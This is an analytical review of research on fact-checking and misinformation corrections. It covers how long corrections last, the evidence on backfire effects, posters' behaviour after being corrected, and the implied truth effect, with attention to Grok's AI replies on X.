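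People also recognised corrections with both details best. This fits the retrieval account, but a replacement fact also fills a gap, so the experiment does not show how much each mechanism contributed. Viewing time is another possible explanation, because participants saw each detail for eight seconds and so spent twice as long on corrections with two.

### A short reason against a bare "false"

Two experiments come closest to testing the choice an AI system faces when it writes a reply. Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues (2019), in *The effectiveness of short‐format refutational fact‐checks*, compared a simple tag marking a claim as false with a refutation of up to 140 characters, the original length limit of a tweet. The tag lowered belief, with no sign of a backfire. The refutation lowered belief no more than the tag after a day, but it lowered belief more after a week.

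The refutation also reduced reasoning in line with the false claim, both a day and a week later. A belief rating taken soon after the correction is therefore the measure least likely to show any benefit from giving a reason. Nearly all the experiments on user replies used that measure, which may be part of why bare denials did so well in them.

Other choices of wording seem to matter less. Pillai and colleagues rewrote tweets from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, so that the verdict came either first ("No, X did not do Y, as A claims") or last. People remembered the verdicts equally well in both versions after a week, and after three weeks they had begun to forget them at similar rates. In four experiments on longer corrections, *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* also found that format made little difference as long as the correction included the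 key elements. The clearest exception was one experiment in which stating the myth before the fact worked better after a delay.

The timing of a verdict may matter more. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) put "true" and "false" tags before, during or after headlines in experiments with 2,683 people. A week later, those who had seen the tags after the headlines were best at judging which headlines were true. They may have already made a guess, so the tag told them whether they were right. This timing favors corrections posted as replies, which most people read after the post.

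### How quickly a correction wears off

A fact-check's effect on belief partly fades within weeks, according to the largest set of experiments here. In *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023) reported eight experiments run during the 2020 US election, with 17,629 participants in all. They found that 66% of the initial effect remained after one week and 50% after more than two weeks.

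*Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* corrects both figures. The share of the effect remaining after one week is 48.9%. The estimate after more than two weeks is 34.3%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −7% to 76%, so it is compatible with no lasting effect. Only one of the six corrections tested at that point still had a detectable effect, and that effect had barely faded.

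How much of an effect appears to last also depends on the comparison. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, assigned people to see false claims, brief fact-checks, both or neither. Different groups rated the claims immediately or after a week, on a scale where higher numbers mean stronger belief.

| What people saw | Belief, tested immediately | Belief, tested a week later |
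|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| Claim and fact-check | 1.92 | 3.82 |
| Fact-check only | 2.37 | 3.99 |
| Neither (tested once) | 4.29 | |

People who saw both the claim and the fact-check believed the claim less than people who saw only the claim, by 1.96 points at first and 1.24 points a week later, so 63% of the effect survived. Compared with people who saw neither, they believed it less by 2.37 points at first and 0.47 points a week later, so only 20% survived. The two percentages differ because people who saw the claim alone believed it more when tested after a week. By then, the fact-check was mostly cancelling out the effect of having seen the claim. The 63% figure is more relevant to an AI reply under a post that people will see anyway.

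#### Forgetting, or changing one's mind back?

Belief in a corrected claim could return because people forget the correction or because it stops persuading them. Swire-Thompson and colleagues distinguished these explanations by asking 410 Americans both what they believed and what the researchers had told them. Another 202 people saw no corrections. The 16 corrections averaged 57 words, roughly the length of an AI reply, and each included a source and an explanation.

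Participants believed the false claims in 11.7% of cases immediately after the corrections and in 27.4% a month later. The next table breaks down those cases by what participants thought the researchers had told them. The "unsure" row is the total minus the other two rows.

| Participants believed the claim and thought the researchers had called it… | Immediately | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| False | 7.0% | 6.2% |
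| True | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| Unsure | about 0.6% | about 5.6% |
| **All cases of belief** | **11.7%** | **27.4%** |

The whole increase came from people who misremembered the verdict or were no longer sure of it. Open disagreement with the correction did not grow.

To measure how far each person's belief had returned, Swire-Thompson and colleagues used a simple index:

belief regression = (belief a month later − belief just after the correction) ÷ (belief before the correction − belief just after it)

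If someone's belief starts at 6 out of 10, falls to 2 and climbs back to 4, the index is (4 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 0.5, so half of the correction's effect has gone. The index was 0.49 across a subset of eight false claims that the researchers chose to be comparable with eight of the true ones. Participants had to pay attention to each correction because they rated how surprising they found it, so people scrolling through replies would probably forget faster.

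Memory of the correction accounted for 66% of the differences between people in how far belief returned, after an adjustment for measurement error. This is a correlation, and part of it could arise because belief affects what people report remembering. Someone who has forgotten the verdict and finds the claim plausible may guess that the researchers called it true.

A better test is to make a fact-check easier to remember and see whether belief in the false claim stays down. Spearing, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Active Engagement with Graphs Improves the Long-Term Efficacy of Fact-Checks*, which reports two experiments with 471 people. Adding graphs made fact-checks more memorable but did not consistently help people tell true claims from false ones. Adding graphs with a multiple-choice question did help, both immediately and four weeks later. However, belief in the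 false claims returned no more slowly, and the lasting benefit came from the fact-check's stronger initial effect. Forgetting does accompany the return of belief, but these results make it less likely that a more memorable reply would be enough to stop it.

#### Does repeating the correction help?

Swire-Thompson and colleagues recommend repeating corrections, but they did not test whether this helps. Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* summarises a Dartmouth-led study in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs, often most among the most misinformed people. The reductions did not last, even among people who saw fact-checks repeatedly. The researchers suggest that the volume of COVID-19 news and misinformation may have overwhelmed the fact-checks. Social media poses a similar problem, because a popular false claim keeps turning up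 in posts that have no correction.

Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, also found little lasting benefit from fact-checking false claims. They surveyed 680 people in the United States, France and South Africa before and after the 2024 Paris Olympics. Seeing a false claim in a fact-check changed later belief in it by only 0.048 standard deviations, which doesn't suggest that the fact-check did harm or that its correction lasted. Fact-checks confirming true statements had large, lasting effects (0.71 to 0.91 standard deviations).

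The fact-checks of false claims had one lasting effect: people who had seen them were slightly more likely to think that the general public would believe the claims (0.125 standard deviations). This inference is sensible if fact-checkers only check claims that people believe, but it could also make a fringe claim seem more popular than it is.

### One AI reply, written two ways

Grok could simply deny that antibiotics cured the man who felt fine the morning after taking them: "This is false. Antibiotics do not cure the flu." Or it could also suggest another reason he recovered: "Antibiotics don't cure the flu, because they only act on bacteria and flu is a virus. Most people recover without treatment, so he may already have been getting better when he took them."

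The longer reply adds two points. The one about bacteria is a reason to reject the claim, but only the one about recovering anyway explains why the man felt better, just as arson explained the fire in the warehouse story.

If researchers asked onlookers straight away how accurate the post was, the two replies would probably lower their ratings by about the same amount. The experiments on user comments suggest a drop of around a tenth of a point on a four-point scale. Answers to a question like "Why did he recover so quickly?" should differ between the two groups immediately, because readers of the bare denial have no explanation other than the pills.

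After a week, the longer reply should also reduce belief more, as the short refutations did in Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues' experiments. The remaining effect would still be small, at 0.06 points if about half of a 0.12-point drop lasted. In Wahlheim and colleagues' work, corrections that included a replacement fact still reduced belief more after a month, but participants had looked at each one for 16 seconds in a study about corrections. No one has run this comparison with AI replies in a real feed, and one reply there is unlikely to match the effects of long conversations with a chatbot, which can last for months.

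An alternative explanation also has to be true. The AI system has information about how flu usually runs its course but not about what happened to this man, so the longer reply says only that he "may" have been recovering already. After a shooting or a plane crash, the cause may not be established for hours or days. If an AI reply gave a cause anyway, it could leave readers with a second false explanation, and the arson result suggests they would readily use it.

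## Whether corrections backfire

A correction backfires when readers end up believing the false claim more strongly, or behaving worse, than if nobody had replied. This does more harm than a correction wearing off, which leaves readers roughly where they would have been without it. If backfiring were common, an AI system that answers hundreds of thousands of fact-checking requests could do a lot of damage.

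Researchers and journalists have used "backfire effect" for three different things. In a worldview backfire, the correction threatens something a person cares about, and they defend it. An onlooker who distrusts doctors might read Grok's reply about antibiotics, think of reasons it must be wrong, and end up more convinced that the pills work. In a familiarity backfire, the correction repeats the false claim, and the added familiarity raises belief more than the denial lowers it. The third meaning concerns the poster's later behavior. The man in the thread might react to a public correction by posting more, or by sharing worse material, whatever he now thinks about antibiotics.

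Large experiments have found almost no sign that corrections raise belief in the claims they correct. There is better evidence that some posters behave worse after being corrected, but it comes from two studies and the effects are small.

### The Iraq experiment

The worry that corrections backfire when they challenge people's worldviews goes back to experiments from 2005 and 2006. In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) asked undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest to read mock news articles in which a politician said something misleading. Some students, chosen at random, got a version with an extra passage correcting the claim. All the students then rated their agreement with the claim on a five-point scale.

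In the first experiment, 130 students read an article about a speech in which President George W. Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The correction described the Duelfer Report, an official American investigation that found Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the 2003 invasion. Among the 33 conservatives, 32% of those who saw no correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 64% of those who saw one. Among the other 97 students, agreement was 22% without the correction and 13% with it.

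Very few people produced the doubling. Only two ways of dividing 33 students give those percentages: 6 of 19 against 9 of 14, or 7 of 22 against 7 of 11. Either way, about four students account for the backfire.

Nyhan and Reifler's statistical case used all 130 students. They scored ideology from −3 (very liberal) to +3 (very conservative) and let the effect of the correction vary along that scale:

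effect of the correction on belief = *a* + *b* × ideology

If *b* is large enough, the effect can be negative for liberals (the correction worked) and positive for conservatives (it backfired). In the study, the correction significantly lowered belief among very liberal students, had no detectable effect from "liberal" to the centre, and significantly raised belief to the right of centre. But the formula fits a straight line across ideology, so a large drop in belief among liberals can raise the estimate for conservatives. The raw percentages also suggest that the correction backfired among conservatives.

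The other experiments, with 197 students, gave mixed results.

| Misleading claim | Group likely to resist | What the correction did in that group |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (autumn 2005) | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% |
| Iraq had weapons of mass destruction (spring 2006) | Conservatives | Belief fell |
| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | Conservatives | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% |
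| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No significant change |

A further experiment, reported only in a footnote, tested a correction to a claim from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* and found no significant effect. So two of the five corrections backfired. The one about Iraq worked on conservatives when Nyhan and Reifler tried it again a few months later with a simpler article and question. They suggest the result changed because the Bush administration had moved away from weapons as its reason for the war, conservatives had come to care less about the war, or the new wording left less room for argument. They also looked at students who named Iraq as the country's most important problem, but only eight of them were to the right of centre. The correction had no significant effect on the strongly committed conservatives.

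Nyhan and Reifler propose that people silently argue against unwelcome facts, and that someone who does this vigorously enough can end up with more arguments for their belief than they started with. Distrust of the media explains the results less well, because a conservative who distrusted the article should have ignored the correction, leaving their belief unchanged. The article's apparent source, the *New York Times* or Fox News, also made no difference in the 2006 experiments.

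### Larger attempts to find the effect

Wood and Porter (2017), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, looked for worldview backfires on a much larger scale. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues. They chose polarised subjects, where a backfire should be most likely, but none of the corrections produced one.

Conservatives, liberals and moderates all tended to move towards the facts. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections had a significant effect in the right direction on 85% of issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives. These percentages partly depend on group size, since a correction reaches significance more easily in a larger group. Even so, the backfire effect that Nyhan and Reifler reported could have occurred on only a small share of the issues.

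An earlier draft of Wood and Porter's work, which covered 8,100 people and 36 issues, did find one backfire. According to Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, it involved the claim about Iraqi weapons. The result depended on how the researchers phrased the correction. Correcting the same claim had also backfired in the original study, which makes chance a slightly less convincing explanation for that study's result. Perhaps there was something peculiar about that claim, at that time and in those words, but the result would then be a poor guide to corrections in general.

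Nyhan himself no longer thinks backfire effects explain much about why false political beliefs last. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) argues that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general the backfire finding was. He describes an emerging consensus that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He attributes the persistence of false beliefs to the ties between group identities and particular claims, and to politicians and media who keep repeating those claims.

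Newer work has not renewed support for the backfire effect. *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026), a blog overview by The Logic of Science, lists more than a dozen studies that failed to find it, several with Nyhan or Reifler as an author. The most recent study listed is from 2023, which suggests that researchers have largely stopped studying the effect.

### How unreliable questions produce apparent backfires

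Several early studies reported this effect even though it is hard to reproduce. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022), in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, attribute those results to survey questions that people answer inconsistently. For example, someone who has never thought about whether Marmite, a British yeast spread, contains meat might rate the idea 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 today and 6 in three weeks. If they read a correction in between, a researcher could record the rise as a backfire.

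Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested whether corrections backfire in two experiments, with 388 and 532 Americans. Participants rated 21 false claims, then rated them again three weeks later. About half of each sample read a correction of around 60 words after each claim, and the rest read none. The researchers counted every case of a rating rising by at least two points.

Ratings rose that much in about 13% and 14% of cases among people who read corrections, compared with about 24% and 25% among people who read none. Corrections therefore roughly halved how often belief rose, but a study without the second group might have reported that they backfire on one person in eight. No claim had a significantly higher rate of such rises with a correction than without.

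Among people who read corrections, the rate of apparent backfire ranged from about 3% to 34% depending on the claim. To find out why, the researchers measured how consistently the uncorrected group answered each question on the two occasions (its test-retest reliability). The less reliable the question, the more often its correction seemed to backfire (the correlations were −0.61 and −0.73). Backfire was no more common for claims that participants considered important or believed strongly, although the worldview account predicts that it would be in both cases.

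An earlier review by some of the same researchers is consistent with this. It covered 31 studies with 72 measures of belief. Half of the measures were single questions, but these accounted for 81% of the reported backfires.

This does not fully explain Nyhan and Reifler's result. They compared separate groups of students who each answered once, so drifting answers alone could not favour one group. But they relied on a single question per claim. With noisy answers and few people, random assignment can easily leave the more convinced conservatives in one group, and only a big difference will reach statistical significance. A small study that finds an effect under those conditions will usually overstate its size and may get its direction wrong.

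### Repeating the claim

The evidence for familiarity backfires was weaker from the start. Swire-Thompson and colleagues trace it mainly to an unpublished study in which people who read a pamphlet of vaccine "myths versus facts" had less favourable attitudes to vaccines than people who had not. Later studies have found little evidence of such backfires.

Corrections should be most likely to backfire when the claim is new to readers, because the correction introduces it to them. Swire-Thompson and colleagues found more apparent backfires for unfamiliar claims, but people also answered questions about those claims less consistently. With only 21 claims, it is hard to tell whether unfamiliarity or inconsistent answers explain the backfires. In Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick's experiments, people who saw only a fact-check generally did not believe the claim more than people who had seen neither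 the claim nor the fact-check, although there was a small backfire in one experiment.

Readers have usually seen the claim in the post before they reach the AI reply below it, and Wahlheim and colleagues found no backfire from repeating the false detail. A chatbot therefore has little reason to avoid stating the claim it is correcting.

The evidence on the two belief effects supports a more modest claim, that people sometimes resist a correction and that politics can make them more likely to. A reply may therefore fail to change the beliefs of the onlookers who most need it. A correction might still strengthen the false belief in a small group with extreme views without this showing up in an average. The usual samples of students and paid survey-takers contain few committed conspiracy theorists, and Swire-Thompson and colleagues did not seek any out. But nobody has reliably identified a group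 in which corrections strengthen false beliefs.

### What posters do after a correction

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, ran a field experiment on 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. MIT News' *Does correcting online falsehoods make matters worse?* describes the method. Each user had tweeted one of 11 articles that Snopes had debunked, such as one claiming that Donald Trump had evicted a disabled veteran for owning a therapy dog. The researchers built bot accounts that looked like they belonged to real people, with at least three months of history and 1,000 followers. The bots replied politely that the article might not be true and linked to Snopes.

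Over the next 24 hours, the users' retweets got slightly worse. The quality of the news sources they retweeted fell by about 1%, the partisan slant of the political content rose by just over 1%, and the toxicity of the language rose by about 3%. The tweets they wrote themselves did not get worse.

David Rand, one of the researchers, thinks attention explains the difference. People take some care over their own tweets but retweet quickly, so a distraction should affect retweets more. In his view, the public reply made users think about embarrassment or other social concerns instead of accuracy. The effects were slightly larger when the bot appeared to belong to the user's own party, which counts against the idea that users were lashing out at political opponents. The experiment did not measure embarrassment or whether users came to believe the false article more.

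Chuai and colleagues' much larger study of community notes found no average change in how much people posted after a first correction. It covers 57,935 events from October 2022 to June 2024, before Grok began replying publicly, and compares posts on which a note appeared with similar posts whose proposed notes never appeared.

The researchers matched the two kinds of post on the author's followers, verification and account age, on topic and tone, and on when the fact-check took place. If a note appeared 15 hours after one post, they treated the 15-hour mark on its matched post as the moment of an imaginary correction. They then compared the change in posting on each side:

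effect = (noted authors' posts after ÷ before) ÷ (matched authors' posts after ÷ before) − 1

An "increase" here is measured relative to matched authors. If authors whose posts received notes go from 100 posts a week to 99, while matched authors go from 100 to 90, the effect is a 10% increase (0.99 ÷ 0.90 − 1), even though the first group posted slightly less than before.

The average response was near zero, but accounts differed. The researchers had a language model score how misleading each account's posts had been in the four days before the correction. The quarter of accounts with the highest scores then published 10.2% more posts than expected over four weeks (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 17.2%). The other three quarters showed no significant change. The researchers examined 14 account characteristics together, including followers and political leaning, and only how misleading the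 earlier posts were clearly predicted the response.

The most misleading quarter of accounts also published an estimated 8.3% more misleading posts, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The misleading share of their posts did not detectably change, so these accounts seem to have posted more of everything. With a second statistical method, the estimated increases were about 2.5 posts a week overall and about 1.3 misleading posts a week.

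Matching cannot rule out that something else changed around the time a note appeared. For example, an account might suddenly find a large audience for false claims about a hurricane. The attention would bring in more raters, making a note more likely to be displayed, and would also encourage the author to post more. A matched author whose hurricane posts attracted less interest would get no visible note and have less reason to post. The increase in posting would then look like an effect of the note, even though the audience caused it. The two groups followed similar trends beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't exclude a change that happened when the note appeared. The study also leaves out accounts that had been suspended, deleted or made private by the time of data collection, and its data don't show whether authors read their notes.

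The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Chuai and colleagues counted only original posts, and Mosleh and colleagues also found no average decline in those. Mosleh and colleagues found their effect in retweets, which the later study did not examine. The evidence that a correction makes people retweet worse material therefore still comes from one experiment covering a single day, and the evidence of an increase among habitually misleading accounts comes from one observational study.

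### Hostile replies

Backfires can look far more common in arguments under posts than in either kind of study. In *Corrective or Backfire*, He, Ma and colleagues (2024) collected about 255,000 replies that disputed false tweets about COVID-19 vaccines and examined how other users responded to them. They labelled a reply "corrective" if at least one response sided with it and none sided with the false tweet, and "backfire" if the reverse was true. They counted 13,482 corrective replies and 11,893 backfires.

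That near tie is weak evidence about belief. Someone who answers a correction by insisting that vaccines alter DNA probably thought so beforehand, and the study by He and colleagues had no measure of earlier beliefs for comparison. Only about one reply in seven got a response, and the study could not detect onlookers who changed their minds without responding. "Contested" would describe most of these replies better than "backfire".

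The study is more useful for showing what kinds of replies draw arguments. Replies that had a corrective effect were slightly more polite and less negative than those that backfired. They also linked to a credible source more often and contradicted the false tweet less bluntly. Wording may have caused some of the difference in reactions, but blunt replies may also be more common under posts with combative audiences. In Bode, Vraga and Tully's experiment, insults made no detectable difference to onlookers' beliefs, so a reply that provokes a quarrel can still inform the people watching.

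Posters may also respond differently depending on who corrects them. Poynter (2017) reports on a study of 229 Twitter exchanges in which the person who had shared a falsehood answered the correction. These posters accepted the correction 73% of the time when it came from a friend and 39% when it came from a stranger. The relationship itself may not explain the gap, because people choose which friends to correct and which strangers to answer.

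People might take a correction less personally when it comes from Grok. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) compared 50 corrections that users wrote themselves with 50 in which they invoked Grok. The corrections covered five heated subjects, including election denial and vaccines. Within 24 hours, 36 of the 50 human corrections (72%) had drawn at least one personal attack on the user, compared with none of the 50 Grok corrections.

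The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the two sets of corrections differed in more than whether AI was involved. Users chose whether to bring in Grok, and those who did may have been milder people or have picked calmer threads. The Grok group also included people who had only asked the chatbot whether a claim was true, and a question is less provoking than a flat contradiction, whether a person or an AI answers it.

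The rules for inclusion may have widened the gap further. A correction had to have received at least one reply, but the stated criteria didn't require that reply to come from a person. Grok normally answers users who tag it, and that answer could have been enough to qualify. A human correction needed a reply from somebody else, and people who reply under a post about a staged shooting or a stolen election are often angry. Attacks also counted only if they targeted the user, so insults aimed at Grok would have been left out. An experiment would have to randomly assign posts to receive a correction from either a human or Grok, with the same wording, and count hostility towards both.

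### Which backfire an AI reply could trigger

An AI reply is unlikely to increase onlookers' belief in the claim it corrects. The experiments that found no backfire effect used short written corrections on divisive subjects, much like Grok's replies. Some partisans may dismiss a correction because of the company behind the model, but dismissing it leaves their belief unchanged.

Corrections could more plausibly make the poster behave worse. An AI reply contradicts the poster publicly, as the bots in Mosleh and colleagues' 2021 experiment did. Those bots were polite and cited a source, so politeness would not necessarily prevent the effect. The posters most likely to react this way are those who already publish a lot of misleading material, judging by the response to community notes. The users in the 2021 experiment thought a person was correcting them, so it is unknown whether a correction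 from an AI would embarrass people less.

This trade-off could be worse for an AI reply than for a note because of where the reply appears. A note also reduces how far the post spreads, and that benefit helps offset any extra posting. An AI reply may reach the poster but few other readers. If a habitually misleading account reacted to the reply as such accounts seem to react to notes, it would publish about five extra misleading posts over the following month. The reply would have to reach enough readers of the original post to make up for those extra posts.

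## Whether uncorrected posts come to look true

Correcting some false posts can also raise belief in the false posts left uncorrected, which is called the implied truth effect. Suppose an onlooker reads Grok's reply under the antibiotics post, then scrolls to another false post, which claims that the flu shot gives you the flu and has no reply. The onlooker may assume that somebody would have objected if the claim were false, and believe it slightly more than they would have in a feed without any corrections.

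Grok's reply might instead remind the onlooker how much health advice online is wrong, so they trust the next post less, even if it is a true one about hand-washing. This general distrust also lowers belief in false posts, so when an experiment finds no average change in belief in unmarked false posts, some readers may have come to believe them more and others less.

### What a missing mark should tell a careful reader

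Readers can reasonably treat a missing mark as evidence that a post is true. Suppose 30% of the posts in a feed are false, and fact-checkers mark half of the false ones and none of the true ones. Of every 100 posts, 15 are false and marked, 15 are false and unmarked, and 70 are true. The probability that an unmarked post is false is 15/85, or about 18%, down from 30%. If fact-checkers mark only 5% of the false posts, the probability is 28.5/98.5, or about 29%, so a missing mark provides almost no evidence.

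More generally, if a share *p* of posts is false and checkers mark a share *m* of those:

probability that an unmarked post is false = *p*(1 − *m*) ÷ (1 − *pm*)

Readers don't know *m*, so their reaction depends on what they assume it is. The effect should appear when people think someone is checking posts systematically, whether or not anyone is.

Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, built a fuller model of this reasoning that allows for mistakes by fact-checkers. It predicts some implied truth effect whatever readers assume about how many headlines get checked. It also predicts that the effect will disappear if fact-checkers mark the headlines they have verified as well as the ones they have debunked, because readers can then tell that an unmarked headline hasn't been checked.

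### The two experiments

Pennycook and colleagues first tested this on 5,271 Americans in the summer of 2017. Everyone rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. For some participants, six of the false headlines carried the tag Facebook used at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a four-point scale, the tag lowered belief in the headlines that carried it by about 0.10 points, roughly as much as a stranger's reply did in the experiments on user comments. Belief in the untagged headlines rose by about 0.03 points, and the rise did not differ significantly between true and false ones.

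That effect is tiny. A much larger one would have been justified, because half of all the headlines were false but only a third of the untagged ones were (6 of 18). Many participants may not have noticed or understood the tag. When the researchers asked some participants about the untagged headlines, 21.5% said that fact-checkers had verified them.

The second experiment, in February 2019, used much more noticeable marks. The 1,568 participants, who all shared political content on social media, said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no marks. Another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones. The table shows the percentage of headlines that participants would consider sharing.

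| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | **36.2%** | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When the feed had only "FALSE" stamps, willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose by 6.4 percentage points. Adding "TRUE" stamps more than offset this increase, leaving people slightly less willing to share unstamped headlines than if there had been no stamps. The model had predicted no difference from a feed without stamps, so something besides perceived accuracy probably affected sharing. One drawback is that the drop was larger for true headlines that nobody had checked than for false ones.

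The participants' explanations fit the model. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought the unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16.0% in the group that saw both stamps. But the instructions gave participants good reason to think this. They were told that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, which is 24 of 32. Since 12 carried a "FALSE" stamp, 12 of the 20 unstamped ones must have passed. Few people scrolling through a real feed know what share of the posts has been checked.

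### Can marking false posts do more harm than good?

Pennycook and colleagues warn that marking some false headlines can make unmarked ones look true. They estimate that if fact-checkers mark fewer than about a third of false headlines, the marks raise average belief in false news and increase its spread. In their sharing results, sharing fell by 13.7 points for each marked false headline and rose by 6.4 points for each unmarked one, so marks increase the total sharing of false headlines when they cover less than 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 13.7), or 32%, of them.

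This calculation assumes that unmarked posts gain as much credibility when marks are rare as they did when three quarters of false headlines had one. The researchers acknowledge that the gain may shrink, and the earlier arithmetic suggests that it should. When fact-checkers mark 5% of false posts, a reader who knows this becomes 70 percentage points more suspicious of the marked posts and about one point less suspicious of the other 95%. Averaged over all false posts, the marks raise suspicion by 3.5 points and their absence lowers it by about 1 point. Whatever the level of coverage, a reader who estimates it accurately becomes more suspicious of false posts on average. Marks do net harm only if readers greatly overestimate how many posts are checked or barely respond to the marks. Either is possible, and participants in the first experiment did respond weakly.

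The share of false posts that get labeled also matters when interpreting the large effects of warning labels. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled experiments that labeled a high proportion of the false posts. On a platform that labels one false post in twenty, belief in false posts as a whole would probably fall by much less than the 27.6% found in those experiments.

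### Studies that did not find the effect

*Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) found no significant change in belief in untagged false headlines. The experiment, run in May 2017 with 2,994 Americans, tagged four of six false headlines as either "Disputed" or "Rated false". Belief in the untagged ones rose by an estimated 0.02 points with the "Disputed" tag (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.11) and 0.04 points with the "Rated false" tag (−0.05 to 0.16). These estimates are close to the 0.03-point increase that Pennycook and colleagues found. As Clayton and colleagues acknowledge, their study was not precise enough to detect an effect this small, so it hardly counts as a failed replication.

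*The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* found no detectable effect for user comments, but it too could easily have missed a change of 0.03 points.

Recent support for the effect is less direct. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment with labels that identified AI-generated images. Participants became more receptive to false claims illustrated with unlabelled, human-made images and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled ones, although the labels had no bearing on whether the claims were true. A missing label may therefore make a claim seem truer even to readers who don't believe that anyone is checking facts.

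The implied truth effect is probably real but small. The clearest evidence for a sizeable effect comes from one experiment on sharing intentions, in which participants were told how much checking had been done.

### General distrust

Clayton and colleagues found clearer signs of the opposite problem, that a warning can make people doubt headlines that have no tag. Before seeing any headlines, some participants read a general warning about misleading articles, modelled on tips Facebook had shown its users. When the headlines had no tags, the warning lowered belief in false ones by 0.08 points and in true ones by 0.12, so if anything it made people slightly worse at telling them apart.

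Tags on individual headlines did not lower belief in true ones. The general warning did, but not among people who also saw "Rated false" tags. These tags may have protected belief in true headlines, perhaps by focusing readers' suspicion on specific headlines.

But specific corrections may sometimes do harm. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false information, but they also made factual information seem less credible.

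General distrust does more harm when more of what people read is true. According to a University of Zurich article about this research, reliable news is still much more common than misinformation in many Western democracies. In a feed of 950 true posts and 50 false ones, a reader who becomes warier of everything doubts 19 true posts for every false one. People already seem to err toward distrust. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a meta-analysis of 67 articles in which participants were worse at recognising true news than false news.

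### Which corrections make silence look like approval

Warning labels are the most likely to produce an implied truth effect. The platform puts them only on posts that fail a check, and readers may assume that it checks every post. Labels can also arrive late. Pennycook and colleagues mention a leaked 2017 email indicating that Facebook took more than three days to tag an article after fact-checkers had disputed it. Until then, the article circulated without a tag while others had one.

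Community notes share these features. Contributors can write notes to say that a post is accurate, but X's rules prevent such notes from appearing on posts, so the public sees only the equivalent of "FALSE" stamps. Wack and Warren looked at 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Contributors had written 2,981 notes to say that 1,557 of these posts were accurate, and X displayed none of those notes.

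Readers can learn very little from the absence of a note, however. Among the posts that Grok rated true or false, notes appeared on 7.0% of the false ones and 1.6% of the true ones. Grok rated 48.6% of these posts false overall, so 47.2% of those without a note were rated false. These figures are approximate, because a second AI model's ratings matched only 80% to 84% of Grok's in a sample. A reader who assumed that notes appeared on half of all false posts and no true ones would put the chance that a post without a note is false at 32%, about 15 points too low. Notes also usually appear after someone has already asked Grok about the post. Of the 968 posts that had a note when the researchers collected the data, only 55 had one before the first such question.

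Corrections from other users should do the least to make uncorrected posts look true, since readers don't expect strangers to check every post. If the flu-shot post has no correction, the obvious explanation is that no one bothered to check it.

AI replies on request are similar in that Grok replies only when somebody tags it. But they have an advantage over notes and labels, because Grok confirms claims as well as rejecting them. Wack and Warren found that 51.4% of Grok's definite verdicts were "true". Onlookers who read these replies are in roughly the same position as the participants who saw both kinds of stamp, for whom the implied truth effect disappeared. Americans seem to expect this balance. In a September 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, the median respondent guessed that Grok answers "true" between 45% and 54% of the time.

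The lack of an AI reply could still make a very popular post seem more believable. If thousands of users have replied and none has asked Grok about the claim, a reader might conclude that nobody doubts it. No experiment has tested this with AI replies.

### If an AI checked nearly every post

Suppose a platform had an AI system check every post and reply only to the false ones. Readers would then be right to trust a post more if it had no correction. The fewer false posts the system missed, the more trust an uncorrected post would deserve. The table again assumes that 30% of posts are false and that the AI never marks a true post as false.

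| Share of false posts the AI marks | Chance that an unmarked post is false |
|---|---|
| 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 95% | 2% |

Readers will trust unmarked posts too much if they think the system catches more false posts than it does. If they think it catches 95% of false posts when it catches 80%, they will put the chance that an unmarked post is false at 2% when it is really 8%. A better reputation for the system therefore makes readers more likely to believe the false posts it misses.

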